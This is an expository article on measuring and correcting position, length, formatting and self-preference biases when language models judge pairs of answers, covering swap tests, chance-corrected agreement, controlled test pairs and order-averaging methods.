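# Position swapping and other corrections for bias when language models compare two answers

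## How a model judges two answers, and what counts as bias

An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate text, usually text written by another model. The practice spread in 2023, when chat assistants had become good at open-ended requests. Older automatic scores count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are little use for evaluating something like a travel blog post. An LLM judge can compare many pairs of posts more quickly and cheaply than people can. However, its verdicts depend partly on factors unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt, and researchers have proposed various corrections.

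Most of these corrections concern pairwise comparison, in which the judge is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one or marks them as tied.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows every step of a comparison. Two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, each answered a question about business etiquette norms in Japan with a list of tips. The judge's prompt contains the question, followed by GPT-3.5's list and then Vicuna's. It instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a code for "A", "B" or "tie". It also instructs the judge to avoid position bias and to ignore the length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

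GPT-4, acting as judge, picked GPT-3.5's list, calling it more detailed and pointing to its advice on dress code and language. The researchers then swapped the order of the two lists, without changing their wording, and ran the comparison again. GPT-4 now picked Vicuna's list, calling that one more detailed and pointing to its advice on titles and eye contact. A pair is called a flip if the judge prefers a different answer after the order is swapped. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the problem.

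Evaluators collect hundreds of verdicts because a single one means little. The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against an opponent or a fixed baseline. Suppose a new version of a model is compared with the old one on 80 questions and wins 40, loses 28 and ties 12. If the evaluator drops the ties, the win rate is 40 out of 68, or 59%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 46 out of 80, or 57.5%. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator counted ties.

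To rank many models at once, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model, which Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, lay out in a form that helps with judges. Each competitor *i* has a hidden strength θᵢ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two answers of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The stronger answer's chance rises to 73% when the gap in strength is 1, and to 95% when it is 3. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Reversing one verdict changes that pair's log-likelihood by the size of the gap. An error between two nearly equal answers therefore has almost no effect on the ranking, while an error between a strong answer and a weak one is real evidence against the judge.

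Benchmark rankings and decisions about which version of a model to release depend on these tallies. Judges' verdicts are also used in training. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a large body of work that uses judges to label preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers from which a model learns what to produce. Training on these labels passes the judge's bias to the model, so a judge that favors long answers is likely to produce a long-winded model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats position bias as a problem of reward design as well as evaluation.

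The main alternative is to show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. This scales better, because ten models make 45 pairs per question but only ten answers to score. It also removes position bias between answers, since the judge sees only one. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores probably drift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Length, formatting and authorship can sway scores as well as comparisons.

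### What counts as bias

A judge is biased with respect to a feature if changing that feature changes its verdict, even though the feature is irrelevant to the purpose of the evaluation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for such changes experimentally, using pairs in which an attribute irrelevant to the task is altered while task-related quality is held fixed, and counts any shift in preference as bias. Experiments can't settle whether a feature is irrelevant, however, because that depends on what the evaluation is for. In practice, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out, whoever collects preference data has to decide which biases are acceptable for the use case.

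Favoring an answer because of its position is easy to classify as bias, since coming first doesn't make an answer better for any sensible purpose. Experimenters can also change the position without editing either answer, which is rarely possible with other features.

Length bias is harder to define, as two examples show. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer is a single sentence saying that there was an independence referendum, and the worse one is a long paragraph about Catalan culture and politics that never mentions the referendum. Another question in the paper asks for a science project plan that is as detailed as possible, so a longer answer may well be better. Length bias can therefore only mean a preference for length beyond what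 the content justifies. This is hard to isolate because adding words to an answer usually changes its content too.

People disagree about whether favoring rich formatting counts as bias, and the answer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that rich formatting sways human judges as well as language models. A judge meant to predict which answer users will like would do worse if it ignored headings and bullet points, but these should not affect the verdict when the purpose is to find the factually correct answer.

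With the definition in place, the four biases that have drawn the most corrections are quick to state:

- Position bias is a systematic preference for one slot, whatever answer is in it.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is usually a preference for longer answers, though *BiasScope* (2026) also includes a preference for shorter ones.
- Formatting bias, or style bias, is a preference for one presentation when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for instance, sets markdown against plain prose.
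- Self-preference is a judge's preference for answers by itself or its model family beyond what their quality justifies. One candidate explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work, is familiarity: judges may favour text that they find easy to predict, and their own text is an obvious example.

### Two sets of labelled pairs

An auditor needs labels from a source other than the judging model to check whether its verdict is right. Much of the research uses labels from two 2023 collections, which contain quite different things.

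MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, with ties allowed. These votes record preferences, which can change. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning, and in 34% of those cases the voter was willing to switch.

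Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to avoid this subjectivity. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not, so there are no ties. The researchers drew the 100 "Natural" pairs from existing preference data, discarding or rewriting cases that depended on taste. For example, they discarded a pair of yes-or-no questions in which the one about lunch was labeled better than the one about a meeting. The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer is meant to look good. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right answer is just "96", and the wrong one fluently explains the general formula but never calculates the number.

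The researchers made most of these traps by answering a closely related instruction instead of the given one. They then ran four ChatGPT-based evaluators on every candidate pair, in both orders, and threw out the pairs that a majority of the eight verdicts got right. ChatGPT's low scores on the adversarial part therefore result partly from how the set was built, and the set does not represent everyday use. But the labels are reliable, since two experts who had not curated the data agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

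### Consistent, unbiased, accurate

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped. It is easy to measure because it needs no labels, but it does not measure how good the verdicts are.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would have no position bias. Swapping the order of the answers would never change its choice, so its position consistency would be 100%. But if the shorter answer were correct in 60 of 100 pairs, the judge would be right on only 40, while random guessing would get about 50 right. Order swapping would not reveal this problem.

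A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still usually be wrong. Zeng and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a small model trained to choose between two answers, on the 134 LLMBar pairs in which the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction. SteamSHP gave the same verdict in both orders on 94.0% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 23.1%. A sensible precaution is to report both consistency and the share of pairs on which the verdict is consistent and correct, as *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) does for judges of speech recordings.

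A judge can also be inconsistent without being biased. If it chooses at random on close pairs, its verdict will often flip when the answers are swapped, but those flips will favour the first slot about as often as the second, whereas a position-biased judge's flips will mostly favour one slot. Brocai and Becker measure the proportion of flipped pairs on which the judge chose whichever answer came first, where 0.5 means an even split.

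Their results also show that a heavily biased judge can rank texts about as well as a more consistent one. They had several models compare 200 school texts for readability and checked the resulting rankings against one based on teachers' judgements. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and on the rest it always chose whichever text came first. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78%. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.676 for Gemma and 0.691 for GPT. Gemma's flips were most common between texts of similar difficulty, where errors carry little penalty under the Bradley–Terry model, and its verdicts on clearly different texts were enough to recover the broad order. This is reassuring for someone ranking items that vary widely, but much less so for someone choosing between two versions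 of the same model, where nearly every pair may be close.

Some researchers also use "consistency" to mean that a judge gives the same verdict when they rerun the same prompt with the answers in the same order. A judge can be consistent in this sense and still be biased, because one that always favours the same slot will repeat its verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias even though it was almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 out of 1).

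### Agreement with people, corrected for chance

Human agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. The trouble is that some matches are luck. Cohen's kappa removes the matches one would expect from two raters who pick labels independently, each keeping their own overall frequencies:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For example, in 100 comparisons between model X and model Y, people might prefer X in 50, prefer Y in 30 and call 20 ties, while the judge prefers X in 60, prefers Y in 30 and calls 10 ties. If they agree on 70 pairs, pₒ is 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 for X, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for Y, plus 0.2 × 0.1 for ties, so pₑ is 0.41. Kappa is then 0.29 / 0.59, or about 0.49. A judge that always chose X without reading the answers would agree with people on 50% of the pairs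 but have a kappa of zero.

Ties matter a great deal in these figures. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters 66% of the time when ties counted and 85% when they did not. Random guessing would give 33% and 50%. Two human voters agreed with each other on 63% and 81%, so a judge that matches people about as well as people match each other will still look far from perfect. (Zeng and colleagues quote the 63% against a chance level of 50%, which makes human voters look worse than they were; the right comparison for that figure is 33%.)

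The same issue affects more recent numbers. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, their best judge on MT-Bench by kappa, agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain this one. If chance agreement were one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. More likely, their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. GPT-4's 66% agreement from 2023, which includes ties, gives a kappa of about 0.49 by the same arithmetic, which is within the range they find.

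The labels also limit how well a test can separate good judges from mediocre ones. All 21 judges in that study have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the same judges range from 0.271 to 0.875.

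## Measuring a judge's biases

Judges have different biases, so an auditor should measure a judge's biases before choosing a correction. Position bias is the easiest to start with, since measuring it only requires running each comparison again with the answers swapped.

### The swap test

The auditor samples pairs like those the judge will compare in use and runs each pair twice, once with answer X first and once with answer Y first. The script should store which answer won, not just the judge's printed label, because "A" refers to a different answer in each run. If the judge never declares a tie, each pair has four possible outcomes.

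| Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Consistent |
| Y | Y | Consistent |
| X | Y | Flip toward the first slot |
| Y | X | Flip toward the second slot |

Suppose the auditor runs 200 pairs and finds 120 consistent verdicts and 80 flips, 60 of them toward the first slot and 20 toward the second. Position consistency is 120/200, or 60%. The net preference for the first slot is (60 − 20)/200, or 20 percentage points. An audit needs to report both numbers, because if the flips had split 40 to 40, the net preference would be zero, but consistency would still be 60% and the judge would be just as unreliable on any single pair.

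The direction of the flips is also weaker evidence of a preference when there are fewer flips. A judge with no preference for either slot would split 80 flips about evenly, give or take 9, so 60 to 20 is strong evidence of a preference. A split of 6 to 2 has the same proportions, but a judge with no preference would produce a split at least that lopsided nearly three times in ten.

Researchers report the direction of the bias in several ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Some report how often the judge picks whichever answer comes first. A consistent pair adds one pick to each slot and a flip adds two to the same slot, so in the example the judge picks the first slot in 240 of 400 calls, or 60%. This rate is always 50% plus half the net preference. Others, like Brocai and Becker, report the share of flips that go toward the first slot, here 75%.

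Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, object to dividing by the number of flips, since a judge that flips on only two pairs out of 200, both toward the first slot, would look as biased as possible. (Their paper shares its main title with Soumik's 2026 study of markdown and other biases, but the two are unrelated.) They propose a score called preference fairness, which multiplies the number of flips toward each slot by that slot's share of all flips, subtracts one product from the other, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. With *f* flips toward the first slot and *s* toward the second, the subtraction simplifies:

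s · s/(f + s) − f · f/(f + s) = (s² − f²)/(f + s) = s − f

Rescaling divides this by the number of pairs, so the score is the net preference with the sign reversed, or −0.20 in the example. An auditor can skip the formula, but the simplification helps in reading their results.

If the judge picks X in one order and declares a tie in the other, the auditor can count the pair as inconsistent or put it in a separate category, but has to say which. Leaving such pairs out makes a judge that often ties look more reliable than it is. Failed calls can distort the figures even more. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest position consistency (0.92) of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. But 96% of its calls on DevBench failed, for example because the output was in the wrong format, so the researchers treat the figure as invalid.

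### Separating the slot from chance and from names

Some flips come from randomness in the judge's output rather than from the slot. Suppose a judge has no slot preference and picks X with probability *q* in every call. The chance of a flip is then 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 50%. A flip rate clearly above 50% therefore means the slot has an effect. A lower rate could come from randomness alone, and the auditor needs to repeat calls in the same order to find out.

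Shi and colleagues ran a sample of their prompts three times each and measured what share of the runs gave the most common verdict. A judge choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 0.75, so only scores well above that show consistency. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench, yet its verdict changed on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Randomness can explain only a small part of those changes. The sample covered only three questions per task and four of the competing models, which keeps the cost of the check down.

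More repeats make it possible to separate the two effects for each pair. Suppose a judge picks X in 12 of 12 calls when X comes first and in 6 of 12 when X comes second. Over both orders, X wins 18 of 24 calls, or 75%. The answer effect, the part of the preference that stays with an answer when its position changes, is 25 points, because 75% is 25 points above an even split. The slot effect is also 25 points, because X's share is 25 points above its average when it comes first and 25 points below when it comes second.

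Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, ran this test on three unnamed models with 12 calls per order. The model gave 12 identical verdicts in at least one order on all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and the data. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that a verdict is stable when the slot preference and the answer preference favor the same answer, and may vary when they conflict. An auditor who repeats calls in only one order can therefore get identical verdicts on a pair even when the judge has a strong slot effect.

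They also found a case of flips cancelling out. On one set of preference data, a model favoured the first slot on 30.3% of pairs and the last slot on 32.6%, so its net preference was close to zero, but it was consistent on only 37.1%. These percentages should not be compared with results from a single swap, because one dissenting verdict among the 24 is enough to make a pair count as inconsistent. In document-ranking data, many of the biased pairs had nearly even totals over the two orders, meaning that the model chose the same slot almost every time, the first on some pairs and the last on others. A balanced split of flips can therefore hide two systematic preferences, and only repeating the comparisons can distinguish them from random choices.

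Tamba's *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* makes a similar criticism of research on multiple-choice tests, where published measurements often reshuffle the options only once and so mix position bias with random variation. The paper proposes running every possible order. Two answers have only two possible orders, so most of the runs needed to test a pairwise judge are repeats of the same comparison.

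An answer's label can also bias the judge. In most prompts, the first answer always comes from "Assistant A", so a preference for a letter looks the same as a preference for a position. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects by renaming the assistants in the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice to get pairs of nearly equal quality, and ran the swap test with both the original and the renamed prompt.

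| Judge | Names | Consistent | Toward first slot | Toward second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

The remaining cases are verdicts in the wrong format. GPT-4's results barely changed, so its bias was toward the slot. Claude-v1's preference reversed, so much of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". Swapping the answers alone could not have shown this, because the names stay with the slots. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) also reports a name bias in newer models, in an experiment where the models compared résumés.

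Because wording can matter this much, a measurement applies only to the setup that produced it. The auditing software documented in *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* calculates consistency separately for each combination of prompt template, service, model and thinking setting. An auditor who changes any of these should run the swap test again.

### How close the two answers are

A judge's measured position bias depends heavily on which pairs the auditor picks. The poor figures from 2023 come from a deliberately hard test. Zheng and colleagues note that their paired answers were very similar and that even people could not always tell which was better. Wang and colleagues, also in 2023, found that GPT-4's verdicts conflicted between the two orders on 46.3% of pairs when the answers were close in quality, but on only 5.0% when they were far apart.

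Shi and colleagues examined this on a larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench, and answers from 10 models with a human baseline on DevBench. The study measured preference fairness, repetition stability and position consistency. On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All or nearly all of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the values are a baseline for later models but don't show how consistent current ones are.

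A judge's results on one kind of task also did not reliably predict its results on another. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.57 on MT-Bench to 0.23 on DevBench, where its flips went almost entirely toward the second slot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference on MT-Bench but leaned toward the second slot by 22 points on DevBench. GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the second slot on MT-Bench and by 13 points toward the first on DevBench. All three judges in 2023 favoured the first answer, but a new judge may not.

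The strongest pattern in their data is that the judge's consistency rises with the quality gap between the competing models. They measure the gap as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, counting each tie or flip as half a win. If the judge consistently prefers a model in 40 of 80 comparisons, consistently prefers its opponent in 20 and flips on 20, the model's win rate is (40 + 10)/80, or 62.5%, and the gap is 12.5 points.

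Part of the relationship between gap and consistency comes from how the gap is measured, and would appear even if quality had no influence on flips. Every flip pulls the win rate toward 50%, so if the judge is only 50% consistent on a model's answers, that model's gap cannot exceed 25 points, however much better its answers are. Still, the general conclusion is probably right. Wang and colleagues found the same thing by comparing different pairs of models, and Brocai and Becker found that flips were concentrated among school texts of similar difficulty.

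The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt made little difference to position bias in Shi and colleagues' data. An auditor choosing a sample should worry much more about how closely matched the answers are. One way to find close pairs is to look at where judges disagree. At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons. On the hardest pairs, the judges often disagreed, win rates were similar, and most judges changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped.

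The direction of a judge's position bias may also depend on how good the answers are overall. In *Fragile Preferences*, which compared résumés and colours rather than answers to questions, models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were worse. If judges do the same with answers, the two biases could cancel out in a sample that mixes strong and weak pairs. Reporting the direction of the bias separately for strong and weak pairs would guard against this.

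### Controlled pairs for the other biases

An auditor cannot measure bias toward length, formatting or authorship by swapping the positions of the answers. This requires pairs of answers that differ in one feature and are otherwise as equal as possible. Soumik built 375 such pairs, and their design is a useful model for an audit.

| Feature | Construction | Pairs | What an unbiased judge should do |
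|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | The same answer in both slots | 50 | Declare a tie |
| Padding | An answer averaging 64 words and an expanded version averaging 178, with no new facts | 50 | Declare a tie, or slightly prefer the shorter one |
| Truncation | A full answer averaging 485 words and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length | 25 | Prefer the full answer |
| Formatting | The same content in markdown and in plain prose, each pair in both orders | 100 | Declare a tie |
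| Authorship | Answers to the same question by models from different families | 150 | Declare a tie, if the answers are equally good |

The score for each bias is the share of verdicts that favour the suspect feature minus the share that favour its opposite. If a judge prefers markdown in 30 of 50 pairs, prefers prose in 10 and calls 10 ties, its formatting score is 0.60 − 0.20, or +0.40. Small samples make these scores noisy. A judge that never ties and chooses at random will usually score between about −0.28 and +0.28 on 50 pairs, so a score of 0.1 or 0.2 from that judge is no evidence of bias.

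A test for length bias needs both padded and truncated answers, because either kind alone can make a flawed judge look good. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets every truncated pair right, because the longer answer there is more complete, but its bias shows on the padded pairs. A judge that ignores both length and completeness looks unbiased on the padded pairs but does no better than chance on the truncated ones. A judge that evaluates only content should have no preference for padding but should still choose the full answer over the truncated one.

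*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) applies the same idea to judges that score answers about images. Some of its edits, such as a minor change to the picture, should not change the score, while others, such as replacing the picture with a black one, should lower it. GPT-5.1's scores stayed fairly stable under the harmless edits. But when Lee and colleagues removed both the question and the picture, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 20% of the possible amount on average, compared with 99% for Gemini 3 Pro. If they had tested only harmless edits, some of GPT-5.1's failure to respond to changes in its input would have looked like robustness.

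Fair pairs are hard to build, and Soumik's dataset had two problems. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand the short answers, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. His first analysis assumed that the longer answer was always in the same slot, which inflated the length scores. He corrected them by counting the words and matching each verdict to the answer that was actually longer. The markdown version was also originally always in the first slot, so a preference for that slot would have looked like a preference for markdown. He fixed this by adding a copy of every formatting pair in the opposite order.

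Zheng and colleagues used a stricter way to pad answers. They took answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. The padding only repeats the original list, so it is hard to argue that the longer answer is better. Ordinary expansions are more realistic, but it is harder to be sure that their extra detail is worthless.

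Authorship is the hardest feature to isolate. Zheng and colleagues gave up on a controlled test because they couldn't easily rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality. Soumik instead asked models from different families to answer the same questions at matched depth. One answer could still be more accurate or complete, so a judge that prefers its own family's answer may be choosing the better one. His first 50 pairs compared only Gemini with Claude, so they couldn't show whether GPT-4o or Llama favours its own answers. He added 100 pairs that include those two families.

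The auditor should also check how people react to the same pairs, since any of these features may help readers even if it looks irrelevant. Soumik asked volunteers to choose between markdown and prose on 30 of his pairs, randomising which answer came first in each pair for each volunteer. One volunteer picked "Response 1" all 30 times. Because of the randomisation, those picks split into 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, and Soumik could discard them as meaningless clicking.

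Soumik used the constructed pairs in a broader comparison of corrections, which covered nine strategies: a plain prompt, order swapping, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, votes by one model, votes by models from several families, and two combinations of these. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges compared the 375 constructed pairs, 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar.

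Few other studies compare so many corrections side by side, but this one is the work of a single independent researcher, and its text and tables disagree in places. One passage gives the number of constructed pairs as 225 instead of 375, and the text gives sometimes two and sometimes three as the number of improvements that remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. According to a list of main claims, all five judges prefer concise answers, but the table shows that three of them prefer longer ones. These errors look like leftovers from revisions, so the tables are safer to rely on. The study's 400 MT-Bench pairs are too few to reliably detect differences in accuracy smaller than 4 or 5 points. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges are well behind the best current models.

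### Why recent measurements disagree

Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges, calls it negligible, and attributes this to better training since the early studies. Lech Mazur (2026), who publishes independent benchmarks of language models, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in April. His judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same short story in both orders. Among the pairs on which a judge picked a winner both times, the median judge picked a different version after the swap on 45%, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%.

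The two tests use different material. Soumik's figure comes from the pairs with the same answer in both slots. A judge that calls these a tie will score zero, even if it favors one position when the answers differ. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers. One of those judges, Claude-v1, was consistent on only 23.8% of near-equal pairs. It would also have scored zero on Soumik's test, so low scores on that test are not evidence that judges have improved.

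Soumik's own MT-Bench results show signs of position bias. His order-swapping strategy keeps a verdict only if both orders agree, and otherwise records a tie. Comparing its verdict counts with those from a single order shows roughly how many verdicts became ties because of the swap, as long as the single-order run matches one of the two calls.

| Judge | Wins declared in one order | Lost after the swap | Lost wins for the first slot | Lost wins for the second slot |
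|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 388 | 42 (11%) | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 302 | 33 (11%) | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 386 | 78 (20%) | 48 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 386 | 53 (14%) | 30 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 383 | 34 (9%) | 28 | 6 |

(Nine of GPT-4o's lost wins are missing from the swapped results, not recorded as ties.) Depending on the judge, between 9% and 20% of wins disappeared. For every judge, more of the lost wins had gone to the first slot than to the second, and the imbalance was large for the two Gemini models. Soumik distinguishes position bias, which he considers negligible, from "position sensitivity", the tendency to change a verdict when the order changes. But purely random changes should affect wins for both slots about equally, so the imbalance suggests a modest preference for the first slot on ordinary pairs, which comparing identical answers could not reveal.

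Mazur's 45% flip rate for the median judge is not enough to show position bias. Two light edits of one story may be practically equal in quality, and a judge that picks between them at random will flip half the time without favouring either slot. Averaged over the models, judges picked the first-shown story 63% of the time, which is stronger evidence of bias. GPT-5.4's 66% is also too high to be the result of chance. In Mazur's worked example, a pair of stories about a midnight bakery, GPT-5.4 chose the first-shown version in both orders.

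The judges could also decline to pick a winner, and they differed greatly in how often they did. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%, but it gave a decisive result for only 55% of pairs, so only about 44% of all pairs had a stable winner. Mazur considers ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the cleanest judges because they combined few flips with good coverage. On average, the judges rated the story shown first 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, but Mistral Large 3 rated the second one higher.

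Mazur built the benchmark because order kept affecting GPT-5.4's judgments in his everyday comparisons, and he hoped to shame the labs into fixing it. His published results cover only short stories, as he had not yet tested longer ones. He also thinks order affects people less than it affects these judges, but the research he cites is about answering survey questions, a rather different task.

Position bias persists. It is close to zero on identical answers, noticeable on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, and severe for some 2026 models on near-equal texts. Comparing two versions of the same model comes close to the conditions of Mazur's test, so an auditor doing this should run the swap test on answers from those two versions. A figure from a public benchmark could greatly understate the bias.

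## Judging in both orders and combining the verdicts

When a swap test turns up flips, an evaluator should avoid showing the same model first every time, because the judge's preference for one position then becomes part of the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers with Vicuna-13B's on 80 questions. They instructed ChatGPT not to let the order affect its evaluation. Vicuna still won only 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second, so choosing the order could determine the winner.

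There are five main alternatives.

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Result | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | A verdict for every pair | Win rates over many questions |
| Both orders, tie on disagreement | 2 | A winner only where both verdicts agree | Cases where a wrong winner does more harm than no winner |
| Both orders, averaged scores or probabilities | 2 | A winner and a margin | Close answers, if the judge gives scores or probabilities |
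| Both orders, then reconciliation | 2, and a third after a flip | A winner and a reason | Small sets where someone will read the reasons |
| Order term in a ranking model | 1 or more | A strength for each model and a slot effect for the judge | Rankings of many models, including data from unbalanced orders |

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described random ordering, which they called the aggressive approach, and the tie rule, which they called the conservative approach. They used the tie rule in their own experiments.

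Random ordering corrects totals, because over many questions the judge's slot preference helps both models about equally, but a single verdict can still depend on which answer came first. If the evaluator tosses a coin for each of 80 questions, a model will typically come first four or five times too many or too few. If the judge has a net preference of 20 points for the first slot, that imbalance moves the win rate by about one point. The evaluator can avoid this by putting model X first on exactly half of the questions, chosen at random. The script should also save the order, because the evaluator can't fit an order term later without it.

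### What swapping removes

Let f(x, y) be the log-odds that the judge prefers answer x when x comes first and y second. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so zero means an even chance, and the scale is the same as for the gaps in strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Exchanging the answers gives f(y, x), the log-odds that the judge prefers y when y comes first. Two quantities then describe the judge's behaviour on the pair:

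slot effect: s = [f(x, y) + f(y, x)] / 2

answer effect: a = [f(x, y) − f(y, x)] / 2

Exchanging x and y leaves s as it was and reverses the sign of a. If s is positive, the first slot helps whichever answer is in it. If a is positive, the judge leans toward x wherever x appears. (The previous section measured both effects in percentage points. Log-odds make the algebra exact.)

The log-odds of choosing x are a + s when x comes first and a − s when it comes second, where s is the slot effect. Their average is a, so the slot effect cancels exactly. This holds for any judge, even if s differs from pair to pair. A preference for the name "Assistant A" also cancels, as long as the names stay with the slots when the answers are swapped.

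Averaging over both orders cancels only the slot effect. An answer keeps its length, formatting and authorship when it changes places, so any preference for them is part of the answer effect and remains in full. Suppose y is slightly better than x, worth 0.4 in y's favour, but x is longer and the judge's preference for length is worth 1.0. The answer effect is then 0.6 in favour of x. Averaging over both orders will give 0.6 however often the evaluator repeats it, and if the slot effect is small, the judge will pick the worse answer in both orders.

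The methods differ most when the slot effect is larger than the answer effect. If the answer effect is 0.5 in favour of x and the slot effect is 1.5, the judge chooses x with log-odds of 2.0 when x comes first (a probability of 0.881) and −1.0 when x comes second (a probability of 0.269). Averaging the two log-odds recovers 0.622, the probability of choosing x without the slot effect. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.575, which favours x, but by less. A judge that always prints its more likely verdict picks the first slot both times, so the tie rule records a tie and the preference for x is lost.

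Such a judge flips its verdict whenever the slot effect is larger in magnitude than the answer effect, so flips concentrate on close pairs. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in GPT-4's scores out of 10. Swapping often changed the result when the scores were within a point of each other, and seldom did when they were three or more points apart.

### Averaging scores or probabilities

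Wang and colleagues proposed balanced position calibration, in which the judge scores both answers in each order and the answer with the higher average score wins. Suppose the judge gives x a 9 and y a 7 when x comes first, and gives x a 7 and y an 8 when y comes first. The tie rule would record a tie because the two verdicts disagree, but under averaging x wins by 8 to 7.5. If the first slot adds a fixed bonus to the score, each answer receives it once, so the difference between the averages doesn't change.

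A comparison with the same number of calls in each condition separates the benefit of swapping from the benefit of extra calls. GPT-4 scored each pair six times, writing an explanation before each set of scores, either all in one order or three times in each order. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 60.9% of questions when all six used one order, and on 62.5% when the orders were balanced. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. Repeating calls in one order averages repeated measurements of a + s, which reduces random variation but leaves the slot effect in place. The gains are in the direction the algebra predicts, but their size is very uncertain because, on 80 questions, they amount to one or two more correct verdicts for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT.

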